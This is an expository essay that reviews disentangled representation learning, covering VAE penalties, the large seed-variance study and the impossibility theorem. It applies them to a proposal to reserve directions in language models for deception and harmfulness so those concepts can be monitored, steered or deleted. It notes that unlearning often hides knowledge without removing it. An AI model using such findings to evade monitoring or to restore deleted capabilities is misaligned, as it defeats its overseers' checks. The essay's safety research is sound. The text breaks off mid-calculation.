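# What disentanglement research teaches about building safety concepts into separable form

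## What it means to keep a concept separate, and why safety researchers want it

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to train neural networks to keep different underlying properties of their data in different parts of their internal state. The field developed around small image models, but more recently some AI safety researchers have wanted something similar for large language models. They propose training a model to represent a few concepts that matter for safety, such as deception or harmfulness, in places chosen beforehand, so that people can read, adjust or remove those concepts. How far the older research supports this plan depends a good deal on what "separate" means, and researchers have used the word in several ways.

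### Factors, representations and a two-number example

A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to an output. A representation is the vector of activations at some point in that computation. The factors of variation are the underlying quantities that generated the input, such as an object's pose, its location and the lighting in a photograph. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard account, in which a value is drawn for each factor independently and an observation is then produced from those values. The network receives only the observation.

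In a disentangled representation, a change in one factor, such as colour, changes only the part of the representation assigned to that factor. For example, suppose a network has to code images of a single disc in two numbers. The images vary only in the disc's colour *c*, from 0 (blue) to 1 (red), and its size *s*, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). The code (*c*, *s*) is disentangled because changing the disc's colour changes only the first number, and changing its size changes only the second.

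A mixed code might be (*c* + 0.6*s*, 0.8*s*). Enlarging the disc changes both numbers, and the first number alone is ambiguous. A value of 1.0 could come from the smallest disc in full red, or from a medium disc (*s* = 0.5) in a duller red (*c* = 0.7). Subtracting three quarters of the second number from the first still gives the exact colour, so the two codes hold the same information and differ only in how they arrange it.

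Bengio, Courville and Vincent made disentangling a goal of the field in *Representation Learning* (2012). They contrasted it with the search for invariant features, which ignore whatever one task does not need, such as colour in shape recognition. They advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical, because the same features may later have to serve other tasks.

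Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) noted in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* that there was still no agreed definition, and proposed one based on transformations that change some properties of the world but not others, as repainting the disc changes its colour but not its size. Other researchers disagreed over which of two properties to require, as *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) recounts. Modularity means that each part of the representation captures at most one factor, and compactness means that each factor is captured by only one part. The code (*c*, *s*, *c*), which stores colour twice, is modular but not compact. Erasing its first number damages nothing else but fails to remove colour, because the third number still holds it. Safe deletion therefore needs both properties. The strict definition in *From Identifiable Causal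 Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal generative models, includes both by requiring that each factor have exactly one group of coordinates and that the groups not overlap.

### Decodable, separate, independently changeable

A concept is decodable if some simple readout recovers it from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished model. Colour is decodable from both disc codes, so decodability is a weak property. It also depends on how the researcher frames the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or yours"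 reached 99%. Even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point central to its case against explaining models after training.

A concept is separate if it has a place that no other concept shares. In work on language models, that place is usually a concept direction, a line in activation space along which the activations vary with one concept. In the clean disc code, colour varies along (1, 0) and size along (0, 1), at right angles. In the mixed code, colour still varies along (1, 0), but size varies along (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the colour direction. A later layer that measures size by how far the activations extend along the size direction will register 0.6 units of spurious size for every unit of red.

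The direction need not line up with a single coordinate, although classic disentanglement research usually required this. The coordinates have no special status in word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that one could scramble the coordinates with a linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights, and have an identical model.

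A concept can have more than one direction. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) ran short biographies, labelled with 28 professions and two genders, through the language model BERT. They looked for where BERT represents gender using two standard methods: logistic regression, an ordinary probing method, and LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Each method found a part of the representation from which gender was as easy to decode as from the whole. A good deal of gender information remained outside the part that logistic regression found, but almost none remained outside the part that LEACE found. BERT evidently holds gender redundantly, like the disc code that stores colour twice. So a direction that detects deception very well could still be one of several that represent it.

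A concept is independently changeable if altering it in the activations changes the model's behaviour on that concept and leaves other concepts alone. Suppose someone deletes colour from the mixed code by setting the first number to zero. A later layer that computes size from the second number alone still gets the right answer, but one that measures along the size direction gets 0.64*s*, so every disc comes out about a third too small. Because the same edit to the same representation can have different effects depending on the later layer, independent changeability can't be established by inspecting the activations alone. Someone has to make the change and observe the model's behaviour.

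Work on steering vectors shows that finding a direction for a behaviour does not guarantee reliable control over it. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. It is usually the average difference between examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, which can be computed whether or not anything in the model corresponds to it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality on a version of Llama 2. Steering often worked on average, but its effect varied between inputs, and earlier studies had found inputs on which it did nothing or had the opposite effect. It was more reliable where the individual differences pointed the same way, and where examples with and without the behaviour lay further apart along the steering direction.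 Braun attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a straight line approximates badly.

### Directions and superposition in language models

Still, language models do often represent concepts as directions. The early evidence came from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The survey by Lee and colleagues lists many later cases in larger models, including several that matter for safety, namely deception, sycophancy, refusal, truthfulness and harmful behaviour.

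Some concepts do not take a linear form. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and GPT-J and two other language models place the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. One study found a linear form for relations that often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer to whether concepts are linear, and that researchers have to specify the model, layer, concept and test data when they make a claim about it. They know of no explanation for why some combinations are linear and others are not. Anyone who wants to reserve a place for deception therefore has to guess its shape and choose a layer. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, worked best at the 15th layer, but the theory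 that predicts linear structure covers only the last layer.

The other difficulty is limited space. A representation with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly keeps track of many more concepts than it has dimensions. Superposition is the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to represent five features with two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra features along overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference of the kind the mixed disc code shows, where one active concept looks like slight activity in another.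 Rare concepts are seldom active at the same time, so the benefit of storing more of them can outweigh the interference. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement is hard, because the field had looked for a few large factors in data that may contain a very large number of small ones.

Two essays from late 2026 dispute parts of this picture. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things, but 99–100% of them became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts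 at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

Both results are about single neurons with several meanings, which the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes from superposition. Rotating the clean disc code by 45 degrees makes each number mix colour with size, but the two directions remain at right angles, so they don't overlap. Directions can also overlap when each neuron has only one meaning. A typical language model has many more neurons than its residual stream (the shared vector that every layer reads and adds to) has dimensions, so neurons with distinct meanings must still write along overlapping directions. That overlap is what matters for an edit to the shared vector, because the edit affects every concept whose direction overlaps with the edited one.

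### The safety proposal

Under this proposal, developers choose a short list of concepts before training and reserve a direction, or a small group of directions, for each. They then shape the data, the architecture or the training loss so that the model represents each concept in its reserved place, and they leave the rest of the representation unconstrained. This makes the concepts separable by construction, so developers don't need to search for them in the finished model. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) tests the idea on small networks that reconstruct colours. At a much larger scale, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to route its predictions partly through named concepts.

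Proponents have three uses in mind. An operator could monitor a model by reading its activations along the deception direction while it works, or strengthen or weaken the concept by adding that direction to the activations or subtracting it. A developer could also delete the concept by zeroing the weights that write to and read from its reserved place. Deletion matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model.

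Their main argument is that a search after training can miss ways in which a concept is entangled or fragmented. Suppose researchers find a direction in a finished model and show that amplifying it makes the model more deceptive. The direction may be entangled with others, so that suppressing it also damages, say, the model's ability to write fiction. Or the concept may be fragmented into several versions for different contexts, of which the researchers have found one. They can't tell from the successful experiment how many remain, and the redundancy of gender in BERT suggests that this is a practical worry. Madsen and colleagues also criticize the tools. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Its features can reconstruct the activations well without matching any unit that the model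 computes with. Madsen and colleagues want training that ties the explanation to the computation, which ordinary training doesn't do.

Safety researchers also want separable concepts because attempts to delete knowledge after training have a poor record. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

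The same study weakens the case for reserving directions for the other two uses, monitoring and steering. Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons in ordinary open-weight models, with no extra training, and used them to detect harmful text and to steer behaviour. The neurons detected harm better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered about as well as trained methods did. Planning ahead therefore has the most to offer for deletion, because for monitoring and steering, reserved directions have to beat tools that already work tolerably on finished models.

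### How the proposal differs from classic disentanglement

Much of the classic research tried to find the factors without labels. Locatello and colleagues summarise a proof that no method can do this for arbitrary data without something else, such as a built-in preference for some solutions over others. A safety team, however, can label examples of deceptive or harmful text, and the colour experiments needed labels on less than 0.1% of the training data.

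The safety proposal is also much narrower. Bengio, Courville and Vincent wanted to separate as many factors as possible. A safety team cares about only a few concepts and can let the model represent everything else in any form, including superposition. If language contains an enormous number of small features, full disentanglement would need an enormous number of dimensions, but reserving a few might use little of the model's capacity.

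The safety team lacks an agreed list of true factors. Older disentanglement research relied mostly on synthetic image sets, where the program that drew each picture supplies the exact colour and size, so anyone can check whether a network has separated them. Higgins and colleagues doubted in 2018 that anyone knew how to formalise the structure of the world beyond such toy data, and Naowarat and colleagues say that the assumption of known factors fails for complex concepts in natural data. Madsen and colleagues had to build their own list. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, which gives a usable vocabulary but no assurance that these concepts are the factors by which text varies.

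Labels for deception come from people's judgement rather than from a drawing program, and another team could reasonably decide differently whether a white lie or a bluff at poker counts. This seems the most serious of the differences, because it affects the test of success as well as the method. A model could put everything its labellers called deception in the reserved place, pass every check that uses those labels, and still keep elsewhere some behaviour that most people would call deceptive.

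## Training without labels: penalties for dependence between latent variables

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued for avoiding labels because people learn factors of variation unaided, labelling takes human time, and labellers may be inconsistent or miss factors that people find hard to identify. Labelling deception raises much the same worry. The field instead assumed that if the factors vary independently in the data, the parts of a good code should too. A training penalty on dependence between the parts might therefore push a network towards that code.

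### How a variational autoencoder works

Most of these methods modify the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from the code. A VAE also adds noise to the code.

The first half of the network, the encoder, takes an image *x* and outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² for each dimension of the code. The program then draws a value for each dimension, *z* = *μ* + *σε*, where *ε* is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These sampled values are the latent variables. The second half, the decoder, reconstructs the image from *z*. Training adjusts both halves to maximise

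(average log-probability of *x* given *z*) − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares *q*(*z*|*x*), the distribution of codes for this image, with the prior *p*(*z*), a fixed distribution in which every dimension is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1.

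In effect, the KL term penalizes the network for encoding information about the image. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image carries no information and adds no penalty. Suppose the network uses one dimension for the colour of a disc. Its means average 0 and have variance 0.99 across the images, and its noise has variance 0.01. The average penalty is then ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Coding colour this precisely improves the overall objective only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that.

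### What each method adds

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number *β* greater than 1. At *β* = 4, coding colour with the same precision adds a penalty of 9.2 nats, so the network codes fewer things or codes them more roughly. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2021) summarises the usual argument that this should separate factors because, under a tight budget, the most efficient way to store information is on separate dimensions. A variant called AnnealedVAE starts with a budget of zero and raises it during training, in the hope that the network will learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that matters most for reconstruction.

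The β-VAE's reconstructions are worse than an ordinary VAE's. Kim and Mnih traced the reason by splitting the KL term. Let *q*(*z*) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The ratio *q*(*z*|*x*)/*p*(*z*) equals *q*(*z*|*x*)/*q*(*z*) times *q*(*z*)/*p*(*z*), and taking logarithms and averaging over all images gives

average KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) = *I*(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

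The first part, *I*(*x*; *z*), is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the image. Penalising it more heavily removes information that the decoder needs. The second part is the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. The prior's dimensions are independent, so reducing this mismatch encourages the code's dimensions to be independent too. The β-VAE penalises both parts, although only the mismatch is obviously related to separation.

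*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) divides the mismatch once more:

KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) = TC(*z*) + the sum over dimensions of KL(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ)).

TC is the total correlation, the KL divergence between *q*(*z*) and the distribution that would result from drawing each dimension separately. It is zero exactly when the dimensions are independent. The remaining sum depends only on the shape of each dimension's own distribution. If colour and size are independent and have equal variance, the clean disc code (*c*, *s*) has a total correlation of zero. The two numbers in the mixed code (*c* + 0.6*s*, 0.8*s*) have a correlation of about 0.51, so their total correlation is about 0.15 nats by the formula for normally distributed variables, −½ ln(1 − 0.51²).

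FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) and β-TCVAE (*Isolating Sources*) both add weight to the total correlation alone. FactorVAE subtracts *γ* times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective. β-TCVAE multiplies the total correlation inside the KL term by *β* and leaves the other parts at their normal weight. The two objectives are equivalent when *γ* = *β* − 1.

Calculating the total correlation exactly would require a pass through the entire data set for every code, so the two methods estimate it in different ways. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each dimension separately across the batch, which destroys any dependence between dimensions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and its success indicates how dependent the dimensions were. β-TCVAE uses a formula that reweights the codes within a batch. In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated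 Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) tested that formula on distributions with known total correlation and found that its estimates tended to be too low, with errors that grew with the number of dimensions.

The two versions of DIP-VAE penalise covariance, which is easier to compute. Both push the covariance matrix of the code towards the identity matrix by penalising the squared off-diagonal entries and the squared differences between the diagonal entries and 1. DIP-VAE-I applies this penalty to the covariance of the means *μ*, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the covariance of the sampled codes *z*.

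Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Turning the clean disc code by 45 degrees and stretching it gives (*c* + *s*, *c* − *s*), whose two numbers have zero covariance if colour and size vary equally widely. They are still dependent, because when the first is at its maximum of 2, colour and size must both be 1, so the second must be 0. After rescaling, this code would incur no covariance penalty, although each number mixes colour with size.

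Low total correlation does not guarantee separation. Kim and Mnih note that a code of pure noise has zero total correlation but contains no information about the image, so the penalty makes sense only when the model is also trained to reconstruct the image well.

Researchers still use these objectives but disagree about their parts. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies the total-correlation penalty to simulations of fluid flow and sets the weight on mutual information to zero, whereas the original β-TCVAE kept it at one. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), which splits the total correlation into smaller parts, calls the role of the mutual-information term controversial. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) relaxes the requirement from full independence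 to partial disentanglement.

### The 14,000-model test

Kim and Mnih reported that FactorVAE separated factors better than the β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets to test whether such differences held up under uniform conditions. They extended the experiment to eight data sets and more than 14,000 models in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

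The study covered six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two DIP-VAEs. The researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths on every data set, with 50 random seeds per setting. A seed fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions, and were trained for 300,000 steps. The data sets contained small images of flat shapes, cars, toys, simple three-dimensional scenes and a robot arm, all with known factors. The researchers scored how well each model separated these factors in seven ways.

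The paper lists the limits of its design. The data were all images, most of them synthetic, with a few discrete factors that varied independently and uniformly. The models differed only in method, penalty strength and random seed. These conditions favour methods that assume independent factors, which makes the poor results harder to dismiss.

### Uncorrelated samples, correlated means

Locatello and colleagues first checked whether the penalties reduced dependence. They ran 10,000 images through each model, sampled a code for each image and estimated the total correlation of the codes. For the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, total correlation fell on every data set as the penalty grew stronger, and most of the other methods also kept it low.

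But after training, people usually discard the noise and use the mean *μ* as the representation. When the researchers repeated the measurement on the means, a stronger penalty went with substantially higher total correlation for the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the reverse of the earlier result. FactorVAE showed the same effect more weakly. In many models, the means were far more correlated than the samples. DIP-VAE-I was the consistent exception, as expected, because its penalty applies directly to the means.

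Cheng and colleagues showed how the noise an encoder adds can hide dependence between the means of latent dimensions. In their example, the mean of one dimension has variance 1 and the mean of another is an exact copy at a tenth of the size, so the total correlation of the means is infinite. The encoder adds noise of variance 0.01 to the first dimension and of variance 1 to the second. The noise in the second is much larger than the copy, so the correlation between the sampled values is only about 0.1. They also proved that, for normally distributed means, if the amount of noise stays between fixed limits, the total correlation of the samples stays below a fixed bound however strongly the means depend on one another.

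Bonheme and Grzes found where this happens in practice by reanalysing 9,000 of the published models. A VAE under a strong penalty makes some of its dimensions passive. A passive dimension has a mean near 0 and a noise variance near 1 for every image, so the decoder receives almost pure noise from it and doesn't use it. Active dimensions have little noise and carry most of the information. Stronger penalties produced more passive dimensions, except in AnnealedVAE, and these caused nearly all of the discrepancy between means and samples. Among the active dimensions, means and samples were about equally uncorrelated. For β-TCVAE on noisy images of shapes, the total correlation of the means reached nearly 2 nats with every dimension included but stayed below 0.04 with only the active ones.

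This happens because training pushes the mean of a passive dimension towards zero but does not decorrelate what remains of it from the other dimensions. Bonheme and Grzes trained a simple classifier to predict the factors from passive dimensions alone. It did no better than chance on the sampled values, but it beat chance on the means, and its accuracy there rose with the strength of the penalty.

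They conclude that the means are still good representations for later tasks and that users may want to drop the passive dimensions. That advice is reasonable if the goal is a tidy set of inputs for a classifier. But the finding is a problem for anyone who needs to be sure that a concept is absent from part of a representation, because readable traces of the factors remained in dimensions that looked empty, even though the sampled codes satisfied the penalty.

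As a remedy, Cheng and colleagues proposed an extra penalty that keeps the average noise small (they targeted a total noise variance between 0.01 and 0.04), so that the samples resemble the means. This produced means with much lower total correlation. But they also observe that low total correlation in the samples or the means does not guarantee separation. In the large study, the separation scores did not follow either quantity.

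### How much the choice of method mattered

The separation scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues measured how well the settings predicted the variation in scores. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance on average, and objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. In many cases, differences between seeds were large enough for a run with a poor setting to outscore a run with a good one.

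These averages seem to come from the smaller 2019 experiment. The 2020 paper also gives the full breakdown by data set and score. In that breakdown, the objective accounts for an average of 43% of the variance, and objective and strength together account for 64%, which leaves somewhat over a third for the seed. Without the data set and the score that the extension added, the averages are again 37% and 59%.

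The breakdown also varies with the dataset and the score. On the car images, objective and strength together explained 97% of the variance in one score and 5% in another. On the toy images, they explained between 73% and 95%, depending on the score. So the seed dominated only in some cases, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones. The shares also depend on the range of strengths the researchers tried, and a wider range would probably have given the settings more influence.

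More recent papers make modest claims for these methods. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) says only that a larger *β* may lead to more disentanglement. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) evaluates models over several seeds and stresses that the field still needs to better understand why some methods outperform others.

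### Recognising a good run

Researchers could cope with variation between seeds by training 50 models and keeping the best, but without labels they need another way to identify it. Locatello and colleagues looked for one and did not find it. No penalty strength was reliably good. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation of the samples can all be computed without labels, but none was clearly related to the separation scores.

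They also tested whether a setting chosen where labels existed would work elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked a seed, a score and a data set at random, found the method and strength that did best, and compared that setting with a randomly chosen model, using a different seed. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the selected setting did at least as well as the random choice.

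| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count in favour of the selected setting, so a random choice would get slightly more than 50%. Selection therefore did almost no better than chance when both the data set and the score changed. Someone who knows which score matters but has no labels for the new data would not do much better, at 59.6%. Good settings carried over consistently only from the plain shapes to the same shapes in colour.

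Reaching 81.9% requires labels for the same data set, and the selected setting still lost almost one trial in five, because a promising setting doesn't guarantee that a particular run will succeed. Reporting the best of 50 models can prove that a method is able to separate the factors, but a user without labels can't tell which of the 50 is best. This fits the same paper's theorem that data alone cannot determine the right separation.

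In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello reports that on seven data sets, labels for 0.01–0.5% of the data were enough to train well-separated models and to identify them, even when the labels were imprecise.

### Independence and orthogonality penalties in language models

A safety team with labelled examples of harmful text is therefore in a better position than the classic researchers were, because it can use the labels to score each run. It could still repeat their mistakes if it relied on penalizing dependence between concepts or on keeping concept directions at right angles.

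The penalty should be computed on the activations the model uses. The later layers of a language model ordinarily read activations without added noise, so a penalty computed on noisy copies could leave the real activations entangled. Baker, Li and colleagues have added VAE-style noise to the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a one-layer transformer language model, and they hypothesise that the noise will push the features away from one another. Tests of this hypothesis should also measure the features with the noise switched off.

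It would also be a mistake to treat a small signal as an absent one. Suppose a penalty shrinks all activity related to a hazardous topic outside its reserved direction to a hundredth of its former size. A later layer can restore that activity by multiplying it by a hundred, and so can someone who fine-tunes the model after the developer has deleted the reserved direction. The passive dimensions suggest a simple check, which is to rescale everything outside the reserved direction and train a probe on it.

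Orthogonality also doesn't determine what the directions mean. The turned disc code has two directions at right angles, one for colour plus size and one for colour minus size, and deleting either damages both concepts. Labels can tie a direction to the intended concept. Even when the deception and harmfulness directions are at right angles, a second copy of deception can exist elsewhere in the model, just as BERT has more than one copy of gender.

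Estimating these penalties is a practical obstacle for language models. The VAEs in the large study had ten latent dimensions, while a language model's activations have thousands. Cheng and colleagues found that the error in β-TCVAE's estimate grew with the number of dimensions, even when there were few. A penalty on a few reserved directions is more manageable than one on the whole representation, but it doesn't control dependence among the other dimensions.

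Variation between random seeds may be the hardest problem to deal with at scale. Reproducing the 2020 study takes about 2.9 years on a single graphics processor of the time, but less than two hours per model, so training with 50 seeds per setting was practical. Nobody will train a frontier language model 50 times to see how often a concept ends up in its reserved place. Developers could measure the variation on small models and hope that it shrinks with model size or stronger supervision, but these experiments give no evidence on either point. Developers could use labels to check whether their one large run had failed, but they would then have to repair the model or train another.

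## Why data alone cannot determine the right separation

In the 2019 paper that reported their first experiments, Locatello and colleagues also proved that unlabelled data cannot identify the true factors. A different set of factors, each a mixture of all the true ones, could have produced exactly the same data.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns two or more hidden factors, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), that vary independently. Formally, their joint probability density is a product of one density per factor, *p*(*z*) = *p*(*z*₁)*p*(*z*₂)…*p*(*z*_d). Under this condition there are infinitely many invertible functions *f*, from the set of possible factor values to itself, with both of these properties:

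- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same probability distribution as *z*.
- Every coordinate of *f*(*z*) changes with every factor. In symbols, ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, at almost every point *u*.

The simplest case has two normally distributed factors. Suppose the colour and size of a disc, measured in standard deviations from their averages, are independent normal variables *z*₁ and *z*₂ with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

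*w*₁ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 and *w*₂ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2.

The joint density of the original pair is (1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the rotated pair has the same density. Therefore *w*₁ and *w*₂ are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Now let *g*(*z*₁, *z*₂) be the program that draws the disc. A second program can undo the rotation before drawing:

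*g*′(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *g*((*w*₁ + *w*₂)/√2, (*w*₂ − *w*₁)/√2).

A disc one standard deviation redder and larger than average has *z* = (1, 1) and *w* = (0, 1.41), and the two programs draw it identically. If each program receives random normal inputs, they also produce any given image equally often. Repainting this disc in the average colour changes only one number in *z*, giving (0, 1), but changes both numbers in *w*, giving (−0.71, 0.71). A representation that is disentangled with respect to *z* is therefore entangled with respect to *w*, and the images contain no evidence about which pair the drawing program used.

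### Extending the proof beyond normal variables

Rotation alone does not work for uniformly distributed factors. If colour and size are uniform between 0 and 1, the pairs (*c*, *s*) fill a square, and turning it by 45 degrees produces a diamond. Its two coordinates are dependent, like *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, so a statistician could detect the change. The proof gets round this by reshaping the variables before and after the rotation:

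1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is the probability of a value at or below the observed one. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix *A* (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Reverse step 2, then step 1.

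For the uniform disc, step 1 changes nothing. A disc with colour 0.9 and size 0.5 becomes (1.28, 0) in step 2 and (0.91, 0.91) after the 45-degree rotation. Converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). If the same disc grows to size 0.9, its new code is (0.50, 0.97). Both numbers have changed, although only the size did. Across all discs, the new codes still fill the original square evenly.

The other steps treat each coordinate separately, so all the mixing comes from *A*. Because *A* has no zeros, every new coordinate depends on every factor. With two factors, any rotation angle works except a multiple of 90 degrees, so the family of functions is infinite. For any number of factors, Locatello and colleagues build *A* as a reflection, *A* = *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ, where *v* is a vector of length 1 with suitably chosen entries.

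More data doesn't help, because the two accounts agree on the probability of every image. In their later commentary, Locatello and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where even a method as simple as copying the labels of the nearest known examples converges on the right answer with enough data.

### The linear exception

Statisticians knew about the rotation problem long before neural networks. Factor analysis models each measured variable as a weighted sum of hidden, normally distributed factors, plus noise. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the ambiguity with a counting argument. Normally distributed data contain no information beyond their means and covariances. With *n* variables, there are only about *n*²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the *n*² unknown weights in the mixing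 matrix.

The problem disappears if the factors are not normally distributed and the mixing is linear. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then recover the independent factors, for example by separating four overlaid signals into their sources. The order and scale of the recovered factors remain arbitrary, and at most one of the factors can be normal, a result that *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) credits to a 1994 paper by Comon. ICA works because a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to normal than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can look for the combinations of measurements that are furthest from normal. In the uniform disc example, the square's corners show which way its axes point, as long as the decoder can only stretch and turn the square.

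A nonlinear decoder removes this clue, because it can bend the diamond back into a square. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA generally has no unique solution, and *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd. For example, if we measure the brightness of two pixels across a collection of photographs, we can replace the second brightness with its percentile among photographs with the same first brightness. This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the first brightness is, so the two are independent. If independence were the only test, the first pixel's brightness would qualify as a hidden factor of the world, and so would the second's if we started with that pixel instead.

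Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem will not surprise people who know this literature. They say its main novelty is that they explicitly construct alternatives in which every coordinate depends on every factor.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models with any decoder, however contrived, and treats all decoders that fit the data as equally plausible. Real data may have more structure. In the disc example, the rival decoder has to undo a warp and a rotation before it draws anything, and a training method that favours simple decoders might never find it.

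Finding the true factors without labels requires a method with an inductive bias that favours some solutions over others, and data from a process that suits that bias. For example, a method that prefers simple decoders always produces an answer, but the answer is correct only if the true factors are the ones that make the decoder simple. Nobody can check this condition from the unlabelled data alone.

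The assumption that the factors are independent matters less. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) reports that when the decoder is unrestricted, knowing the distribution of the factors is not enough to identify them, whether or not they are independent. Additional information, such as labels or the order of frames in a video, can determine which separation is right.

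If a team has labels for deception, the theorem doesn't apply to that concept, but discovering dangerous concepts that nobody has thought to label still requires inductive bias.

### Why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed

Some VAEs separate factors without labels, so they must have a helpful bias. Its source isn't obvious, because the usual prior is symmetric under rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that the VAE objective is also unchanged by rotation if the encoder's noise can rotate with the code. They trace the bias to a shortcut that makes training tractable. Standard encoders add noise independently to each dimension, so the noise can't rotate with the code.

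A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a one-unit change in colour moves the image a distance of 4 in pixel space, and a one-unit change in size moves it a distance of 1 at right angles. The encoder adds noise with variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² to the two code dimensions. When the noise is small, the KL penalty depends on the noise only through the product *σ*₁²*σ*₂², so let that product be 0.0001. The resulting squared error in the image is

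*σ*₁²ℓ₁² + *σ*₂²ℓ₂²,

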